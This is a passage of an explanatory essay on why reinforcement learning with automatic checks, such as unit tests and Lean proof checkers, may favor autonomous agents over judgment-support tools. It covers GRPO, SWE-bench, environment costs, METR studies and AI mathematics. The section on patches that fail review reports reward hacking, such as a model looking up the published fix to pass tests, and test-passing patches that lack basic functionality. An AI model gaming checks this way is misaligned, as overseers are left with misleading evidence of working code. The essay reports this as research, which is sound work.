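# Why reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks favors autonomous agents over judgment-support tools

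## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. AI companies now depend on this method to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some tasks can be scored far faster than others. A computer can run a new program against a set of tests in seconds. It may take ten years to find out whether advice to leave an office job and retrain as a nurse was good, and even then nobody can see how the other career would have gone. Some researchers infer from this difference that AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves will improve faster than those that help people make decisions. The inference could hold even if every company wanted good advisers more than good agents, because it concerns what companies are able to train.

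### How a score trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and reinforcement learning comes after that. Lambert's textbook chapter, *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, describes it as a short cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model's internal numbers to make correct answers more likely, and repeat with the same questions, in some cases hundreds or thousands of times. Nobody has to write a good answer for the model to copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that this is useful because, for many tasks, people cannot easily demonstrate how to reach the right result but can check whether the model reached it.

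Researchers call the score a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and then scores every attempt during training. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. A good explanation is clear, accurate and complete, but there is no single correct text to compare it with, so the reward is an estimate of what the raters would have liked.

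A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead. In one of Lambert's examples, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer from its response, compare it with the correct answer, 77, and award 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the check is usually a unit test, which runs the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs are known. If the task is to compute Fibonacci numbers, the test confirms that inputs of 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. Lambert and co-workers first called the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but they dropped that name because many different programs can pass such a test, so a check does not require a single true answer to compare against. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use such training successfully, and the rest of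 the industry soon followed.

Both kinds of training pursue the same goal with a different score plugged in. In simplified form, the goal that Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set out is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

where *x* is a question, *y* is the model's attempt at it, and *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The training process looks for the *θ* that gives the highest average reward *r*. With human feedback, *r* is the reward model's score, usually less a deduction for drifting far from the original model. With a verifiable reward on a mathematics problem, *r* is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.

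A model learns from a reward of 1 or 0 only when its attempts get different rewards. Suppose it makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and three pass the tests. The average reward is 3/8, so each passing attempt is 5/8 above the average and each failing one is 3/8 below it. A common family of training methods uses these differences to decide which attempts to make more likely and which to make less likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that automatic checks are less noisy than human preferences, but that successes may be rare and the checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. The Fibonacci test, for example, doesn't measure whether the code is readable or whether anyone needed it.

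### Agents and tools

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human involvement. Given a bug report, a coding agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, tries again if they fail, and returns a repaired program. A judgment-support tool is an AI system whose output is meant to help a person make a better decision. It might list the reasons for and against accepting a job offer, or give a doctor a summary of the evidence on a treatment. "Augmentation" means building and using such tools.

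The same model can serve as a coding agent or a judgment-support tool, but evaluating its output requires different evidence in each role. The repaired program is enough to evaluate the coding agent's work. To evaluate the tool's, an observer needs to know what the person decided, what resulted, and what the person would have done without the tool.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, lists three conditions an environment must meet for a system to practice a task in it (quoted in Willison, 2025). It must be resettable, so that each attempt can start from the same point; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable by some automated process. A folder of code meets all three conditions, but a person facing a job offer meets none of them very well. The person cannot unhear one piece of advice before trying the next and makes the decision only once, and there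 is no automated process for grading the result.

A rival explanation for agents' lead has less to do with rewards. *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 research announcement from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that laboratories often treat the ability to work autonomously as a model's most important capability, and so do not optimize models and interfaces for people who stay involved. It quotes the documentation of one leading model, whose makers found its benefits less clear in interactive, "hands-on-keyboard" use than in long autonomous runs. Thinking Machines was presenting a more interactive product, so it had an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, part of the gap comes from choices that companies could reverse without a new way of scoring advice.

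### From Ought to the verifier's law

The worry is older than today's chatbots. In about 2018, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended $525,000 for Ought, a new non-profit research organization founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller. Ought's stated purpose was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Its *Our Mission* observed that machine learning works best with a well-defined task, plenty of data and a clear objective. In Go, the task is to play a game, the data are records of human games, and the objective is to win. *Our Mission* then asked what the task, data and objective would be for a system that supports thinking.

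Training a machine to help people think is difficult partly because the task is unclear: nobody knows how the person and the machine should interact. Data are also scarce because most thinking happens in people's heads, and only its inputs and outputs are recorded. The objective is the hardest of the three problems. People value thinking mainly for the better plans and outcomes it leads to, but these come late and rarely, so a system that learned from them would face what Ought called "sparse, delayed rewards". Ought had in mind questions such as "What should I do with my life?" and predicted that thought and reflection might fall behind as machine learning transformed everything with good metrics.

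Part of this argument is out of date, because language models have since been trained on an enormous amount of written human reasoning. This eases the shortage of data, and the models answer questions about careers and relationships fluently. The problem with the objective remains. Stuhlmüller explained it in a 2019 talk with the question of whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One answer is that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another is that the surgery pays for itself over ten years. Both look equally good to someone without medical knowledge. Stuhlmüller pointed out that the results of some decisions may take ten years or longer to arrive and still be open to interpretation. He added that checking the reasoning is also hard, because people ask experts about things they know less about themselves. Ought's remedy was to break such questions into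 smaller ones that a person could check. This was an early relative of process supervision, which rewards the steps of reasoning instead of only the result.

In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also gave money to Ought, turned the worry into a forecast about society. Christiano compared persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many strategies and keep the ones that work, but trial and error is less useful for helping Bob decide because there is no quick feedback. Christiano argued that easily measured goals already had an advantage, and that machine learning would widen it by making the number of trials enormous. This argument is separate from the essayist Gwern Branwen's case that tools become agents.

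The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the idea its best-known form in 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the fact that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for a population would take years. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and Wei breaks verifiability into five properties.

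Objective truth means everyone agrees on what a good solution is. A task is fast to verify if a check takes a few seconds, and scalable to verify if many checks can run at once. Low noise means the result of a check closely matches the real quality of the solution. Continuous reward means solutions can be ranked from better to worse, so a nearly correct solution gets a higher reward than one that is far off. The table applies these properties to three tasks.

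| Property | Fixing a bug | Forecasting an election | Advising on a job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, where the tests express what the program should do | Yes, the official result | No; people weigh pay, family and interest differently, and change their minds |
| Fast to verify | Seconds to minutes | Weeks or months, unless the election is already over | Years |
| Scalable to verify | Thousands of copies can run at once | Partly; one result grades any number of forecasts, but elections are few | Poorly; each person decides once |
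| Low noise | Good with thorough tests, poor with thin ones | Poor for one election, better over hundreds | Very poor; luck, the employer and the person's own effort all intervene |
| Continuous reward | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Yes; if the candidate wins, a 70% forecast scores better than a 55% one | Only through substitutes such as a satisfaction rating |

The election column shows that the lack of a right answer cannot be the whole difficulty with judgment, because the election has as objective an answer as the bug fix and still gives slow, noisy feedback. The last entry for the job offer is a proxy, a quick measure used in place of the outcome that matters. A company can ask people straight after the conversation whether they found the advice helpful, which is cheap and easy to repeat a million times. Christiano gives reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty as an example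 of an easy goal, and increasing what the person knows as an example of a hard one. Advice therefore has a fast reward available, but possibly for the wrong thing.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those are easy to verify. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wei also remarks, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. Wei also does not measure whether the relationship is "proportional". The mechanism is more persuasive than the track record, since quick checks let a training run make many adjustments, each based on a lot of information. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the same idea to the economy. They expect the cost of automating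 work to fall faster than the cost of verifying it, which creates a "Measurability Gap" between what agents can do and what people can afford to check.

### The four premises

Put together, these sources suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Progress in training depends on a fast, cheap and accurate reward.
2. Coding and mathematics have such a reward, while advice and deliberation lack it.
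3. The tasks that have it are the ones an autonomous agent can do alone.
4. Skill gained on those tasks does not carry over to judgment.

The conclusion is that judgment-support tools improve more slowly than autonomous agents. This would be true even if the tools were getting better every year.

The claim about progress and reward is a claim about engineering. A test that takes ten seconds can run 8,640 times a day on one machine, while an outcome that takes ten years to appear allows one round of learning per decade. Companies' spending is consistent with the claim. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, where models attempt tasks and receive rewards. A training method that worked well with only a handful of examples, as human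 learning sometimes does, would weaken the claim.

Evidence that the reward need not be very accurate might also weaken the argument. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. The copy trained on mathematics with an answer checker rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on a standard mathematics test. A copy trained on open-ended conversation, scored only by a reward model and without reference answers, reached 79.2% on the same test. The copy trained with the checker did slightly better on the hardest competition problems. A reward model is also fast and cheap, so the result casts more doubt on the importance of accuracy than on that of speed and cost. The experiment is too small to settle what happens in the largest training runs.

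Whether advice and deliberation lack a good reward is partly an engineering question and partly a conceptual one. Engineering can make tasks easier to verify. Wei notes that advance work, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases, makes a laborious check instant. Better models also help. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* looks back at a task that asked models to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when graded as right or wrong, but counting how many of 14 requirements each attempt met showed that models had been improving since GPT-3.5. The task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards in 2023 because the attempts were too poor to tell apart. The conceptual question is what makes one life better than another for the person living it, which better attempts and longer checklists will not settle. For example, two advisers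 can agree on every likely consequence of a job offer and still disagree about whether to take it.

The argument depends on a conceptual link between verifiable tasks and autonomous agents. Without it, the other premises show only that skills without a good reward lag behind skills with one, not that judgment-support tools lag behind agents. The case for the link is that if a task can be checked without a person, the whole task can run without one. But checkable work can also go to someone who still makes the decisions, as when a model suggests a line of code and a programmer accepts or rejects it. And the results of some work that companies would like to hand to agents, such as running a business, take about as long to appear as the results of advice.

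Carry-over from verifiable to unverifiable tasks is also an engineering question, and it is the most openly disputed premise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed it in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He was very confident about verifiable tasks but had a little doubt about unverifiable ones, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. Patel objected that the emphasis on verification implied a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei answered that models already generalized substantially from verifiable to unverifiable tasks, and that in the bad case this generalization would remain incomplete. Amodei sees unpublished results, but he also runs a company whose prospects depend on the answer.

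In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, gains from training on checked mathematics appear to carry over only partly to conversation. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons. Training on checked mathematics, with no conversation, raised that to 29.9%, while training on conversation with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. More checked problems did not close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects, reached 30.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with the premise that nothing carries over, but they fit a weaker premise well, that much less carries over than direct training would give. However, AlpacaEval records only which answers a judge prefers on reading them, not whether advice about a decision such as a job offer still looks good years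 later.

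## Software agents trained and run against tests

Bug fixing is the clearest case for the argument because programmers who repair a fault usually write tests for it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past problems in open-source programs, reuses those tests. According to Epoch AI, a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the repair, then writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. A computer applies the patch and runs both the tests that failed before the repair and tests that already passed, so that a model cannot fix one function by breaking another. Giving a patch a reward of 1 if it passes all these tests and 0 otherwise turns the benchmark problem into a training task.

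### One training step

Take a calendar program that wrongly rejects 29 February. A model makes eight attempts at the repair, each on a fresh copy of the code, and two of them pass the tests. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for learning from such a group. It first appeared in the paper DeepSeekMath, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, and DeepSeek later used the approach on a larger scale to train R1. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt:

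$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of attempt *i*, *r̄* is the mean reward of the group, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around the mean. With two passes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.25)^2 + 6(0-0.25)^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$$

Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive advantages and six negative ones sum to zero. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the number of attempts when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less is also common and would give +1.62 and −0.54.

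A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, so training makes all the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failing attempts less likely. A limit keeps a single update from changing the model too much. If the limit is 20%, a token that had a 10% chance of appearing gets no further credit once its chance reaches 12%. Some older methods train a second model to predict how well an attempt will go, but GRPO saves computation by using the group's average instead.

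The model learns as little from eight passing patches as from eight failing ones. In either case, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Tao and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, and other versions add a tiny number to the denominator, which has the same effect. Even if one of eight passing patches is elegant and the other seven are barely readable, the model learns nothing from the difference, because the tests give them all the same reward.

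The chance of getting a useful mixture depends on the size of the group. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, a group of *G* attempts contains at least one pass and one failure with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures only about 15% of the time, while 64 attempts will do so about 73% of the time. This fits what people in the industry told Barber and Denain. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

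### Runs of many steps

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe how the mathematics changes when a model works in many steps, as a coding agent does. In the simpler kind of training, an attempt ends as soon as the model responds. An agent's attempt continues through a series of actions, each of which may change the environment, and the agent sees only part of the result. The goal becomes the total reward over the run:

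$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the environment at step *t*, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's action, *T* is the number of steps, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest version of a bug fix, the reward *R* is zero at every step until the tests run at the end. GRPO then works much as before. It computes an advantage from the final reward and applies it to every token the model wrote, leaving out the text that came back from the tools.

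This method is crude because it gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Suppose one of the six failing attempts at the calendar bug immediately finds the right file and the faulty line, but then makes a mistake in the correction. The good search receives −0.58 along with the bad edit. If a passing attempt includes opening ten irrelevant files, those steps receive +1.73. Tao and colleagues argue that this becomes a serious problem when runs reach tens or hundreds of tool calls. They tested a remedy on long document searches, not on software. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of the known correct answer, given what the agent has found so far. A call that halves the remaining gap receives a credit of log 2, about 0.69, and a call that adds nothing receives zero.

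With this method, a small model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, rose from 7.2 to 35.6. The 7.2 is the model's score before any training, so other kinds of reinforcement learning would probably have produced some of that rise too. The method also needs the correct answer in advance, so it gives finer feedback mainly where the final result was already easy to check. Repetition also helps in software, because a trainer can restart work on the same bug hundreds of times, and over enough runs the useful searches should appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones.

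### What the environments cost

A coding environment usually comes as a container, which packages the program's code with the other software it needs to run. The training system resets the environment by deleting the container and starting another, which can be quick. The open-source system in *Orchard* (2026) took 26 seconds to create 1,000 such environments, run four commands in each and delete them all.

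Training uses many containers at once. In the experiments in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), each model update drew on 16 tasks with eight attempts apiece, so 128 separate environments ran in parallel. For a small model in ordinary containers, an attempt took an average of 277 seconds of interaction, plus 15 seconds to compute the reward. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that running so many containers takes a great deal of memory, processing and storage, and often destabilizes the system. It replaces the containers with two models, one that predicts what each command would have returned and another that evaluates the finished patch. This makes training easier to run, but the reward is then a model's assessment of the patch rather than the result of running the tests.

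Writing the tasks also costs money. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and up to $20,000 for especially complex software tasks. A replica of a website for agents to practice on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

Running a task can cost as much as buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

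$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

That is for one training run. If a company uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. These figures come from people who sell environments and were arguing that AI companies should pay more for them. Their $15 was also the retail price of tokens from xAI's model Grok 4. They justified using the retail price by saying that the company could have sold the same computing power to customers. Even at that price, each attempt costs only $7.50.

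AI is making part of the work of building training tasks cheaper. *EnvAgent* (November 2026) tested agents that take a code repository and build an environment where its code runs. Across 54 repositories, its system succeeded on 36 to 49, depending on the model, while simpler agents succeeded on 20 to 28. One of the simpler agents cost an average of 75 cents per run. Besides a working environment, a training task needs an objective and a grader that a model cannot easily fool.

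Estimates of total spending vary widely. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, put Anthropic's spending on environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed. It expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Demand has grown since. In September 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported new funding for Snorkel AI, which sells training data and environments. *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026) gave the company's annualized revenue as more than $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier, and listed coding data among the products in greatest demand. Snorkel's experts also work in law and medicine, so not all of the money goes to tasks that a computer can check.

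### Checking while the agent works

Tests remain useful after training. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), published in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explained that if a task is easy to check, a company can train models on it and the agent can check its own work while doing it. An agent building a large program can write tests, run the program against them, fix what fails and keep going for a very long time. A bad decision usually does limited harm because a later test exposes it. Several agents can write tests separately, which reduces the risk that one misunderstanding ruins the project. On many other tasks, agents make similar mistakes but have trouble noticing them.

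Greenblatt divides tasks into three levels:

1. Software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, so that both the company and the agent can check the work.
2. Tasks that the company can readily check during training but that the agent cannot easily check for itself.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

A forecast of a past election would fit the middle level, because the company knows who won and can score the forecast, but the model must give a probability without seeing the result. Advice on a job offer belongs at the bottom level, where neither the model nor the company can check the work. Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more when agents can no longer check their own work than when the company can't check it either.

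If that is right, it complicates the argument that autonomous agents lead because of the rewards companies use to train them. Much of their lead in software would instead come from tests they run during the job. Even with an excellent way to score career advice in training, an adviser could then improve less than a coding agent did, because it could not check halfway through a conversation whether its advice was any good. However, Greenblatt did not measure either gap.

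The usual measure of how long a task AI agents can handle is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which a model succeeds about half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee. Greenblatt estimated that by March the horizon for easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas was between a month and several years, if the agent could spend roughly what human labor would cost. He put the horizon on such tasks at around 20 times the one on METR's tasks, though he had previously expected a factor of about four. He expected the horizon on these easily checked tasks to reach years to decades by the end of 2026.

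These figures are for 50% success. For 90% success, Greenblatt expected horizons of hours or days even at the end of the year. He explains the very long horizons by arguing that an agent that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes has no obvious point at which it must stop making progress, so each doubling should be easier than the last.

Part of Greenblatt's evidence came from his own projects, in which he had agents work with almost no help on two pieces of software that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years each. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but left bugs and missing features. In the other they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Code quality was low in both. Greenblatt had spent an hour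 or two writing instructions, and had to remind the agents of their priorities and push them to continue when they treated the work as finished. He did not name the programs, so outsiders cannot compare the results.

The agents did less well on an AI research task, in which Greenblatt asked them to improve something that people had already optimized heavily. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They mostly tried small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or choosing which ones to pursue. He also considers their taste and judgment weak in many areas and slow to improve.

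A commenter on the analysis suggested that the big software projects also succeeded because they divide easily into small jobs. An unlimited supply of programmers could copy an existing program even if each worked on it for only a few days. Each newcomer could pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, write the missing piece and run the other tests to make sure nothing broke. The project might take years of work in total, but no one would need to understand it for longer than a few days. By this standard, the commenter suggested, the agents' true horizon might be a few days or a week. Such a team would probably also write code that is hard to maintain and make many mistakes in areas the tests did not cover, which is roughly the pattern in the agents' work.

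Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that his estimates already assumed a limited budget rather than an endless supply of labor, and that an agent with a one-week horizon in this narrower sense could still speed up AI research considerably. The disagreement matters for predicting which tasks come next. If reinforcement learning on tests explains most of the success, more of this training should produce similar results wherever companies can write a grader. If most of the success comes from dividing work into small jobs, the results will be weaker on work that one person or agent has to understand as a whole, even when the finished product is easy to grade. The two explanations are hard to separate in software because tests also make it safe to hand a small job to a newcomer.

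### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

A test checks only what its author thought to check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much this matters. A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to change a program, and merging it into main means accepting it into the official version. METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide which PRs to merge, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

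Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% approval as a full score, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this correction, the models' scores from maintainers were still about 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

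Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the original problem, although they passed every test. The pass rate rose sharply from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests and still lacked basic functionality. In GRPO, any of these patches would have earned the same positive advantage as a patch that a maintainer would have accepted.

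The study also contains some direct evidence that checkable skills improve faster. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from the tests. METR treats this as weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at models that were the best available on release. The gap between the two scores appeared in all three projects. But the models had one disadvantage in the comparison, since each had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

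Tests can also reject valid solutions. Programmers often write them to confirm one particular fix, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such tests can be too strict to accept other valid fixes. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have some flaw. In METR's smaller check of patches that had failed the tests, maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems.

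People who build environments worry more about deliberate exploitation, or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Barber and Denain found that preventing it was their interviewees' most consistent priority. A model might look up the published solution or search the project's later history for the programmer's own repair. If one of the two passing attempts at the calendar bug had done this, it would have received the same +1.73 as the legitimate one, and the model would have become more likely to cheat next time. So even in software the verifiable reward is a proxy, though a far better one than asking people whether they liked a piece of advice.

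### Software agents in late 2026

By December 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Models have helped move Bun, a large toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in a week. Progress has been faster than even careful forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reports that the software predictions they made on 14 January for all of 2026 already looked much too conservative by February.

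It is harder to say how well agents handle projects that would take a person months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), an update to its measurements, raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the others. Even with the added tasks, the upper end of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. Claims about much longer work therefore rest mostly on individual projects like Greenblatt's. The figures from METR's merging study may well understate how well current agents would do with maintainers, because the newest model in the study was more than a year old by December and had improved on the previous Claude model mainly in code quality.

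## Mathematics and code completion as checkable work without an autonomous agent

Being checkable and being autonomous are separate properties of work, though the argument's third premise roughly equates them. They are easy to confuse in software, where the tests that score a repair also let an agent work for hours without supervision. The table gives an example of each combination of the two properties.

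| | Works autonomously | Assists a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | An agent that searches for mathematical proofs and runs each attempt through a proof checker | Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit |
| **Hard to check** | Language models that run a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days | ChatGPT, when someone asks it whether to accept a job offer |

If the premise were strictly true, nothing would belong in the top right cell. The bottom left cell also matters, because an agent whose results arrive late should be about as hard to train as an adviser.

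### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics can be even easier to check than software. Proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, are precise enough for a computer to check every step. An agent can write a proof, read Lean's error messages, correct the proof and try again. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) tested agents of this kind on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best agent solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that only alternated between writing and checking could solve the same nine, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

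That was in May 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

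Most of these results came from a single prompt each. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI gave each such prompt to a single AI agent. The agent then worked on the problem alone until it had a result. A proof changes nothing in the outside world, unlike an edit to a company's software, but the work was still unattended, so the release fits the third premise quite well.

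The better counterexample is a mathematician who uses the same checker to verify their own papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes doing this with AI and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. The AI system may translate the proof into Lean with little supervision, but the mathematician chooses the problem and uses the result to decide whether the paper is ready to publish. Training a model to write valid Lean proofs would improve it for Taylor's purpose as well as for OpenAI's.

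### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It doesn't check that this statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

and holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy it when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean refers to "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 then gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement anyway, and would only reject attempts to prove it.

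A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the code stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, a case that Fermat could prove. A correct proof of that case would pass the check, but the full theorem would remain unproved. An expert can usually spot this kind of mistake in a short statement. One of OpenAI's results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines to state and relies on a definition from Lean's standard library. But the company Axiom has verified a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena article, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

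About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a training run that gave a reward of 1 whenever the code passed would treat this result as a proof of the main theorem unless something else compared the two statements. The check is valuable when the code does cover the theorem. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, which is the kind of mistake Lean catches, and none of the three had Lean code.

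The check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the Xena author's computer ran out of memory while checking it. The check succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Even when a proof is valid and proves the right statement, its human author may be unable to explain it. This has become a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* observes that AI makes it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they are studied. For 2027, the conference limits each author to five submissions and makes submissions public with their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

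Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and why the result matters. AI may help prepare the slides but may not give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The conference thus checks an author's understanding separately from the proof.

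That check is slow. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if they split them. A conference can manage that, but a training run could not, because eight attempts at each of 4,000 problems would produce more than 13,000 hours of video. The reward would also depend on how well a person could explain the result after working with the model. That is much closer to what a judgment-support tool should improve than the validity of the proof is.

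In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could use them to do many other things, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to care about human understanding, though he allows that people might be happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. In that case, much of mathematics could become autonomous without anyone finding a way to score human understanding.

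### Cursor Tab and the accepted suggestion

Code completion is a stronger counterexample, because the training signal comes from the person the system assists. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit after every typed character or cursor movement. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

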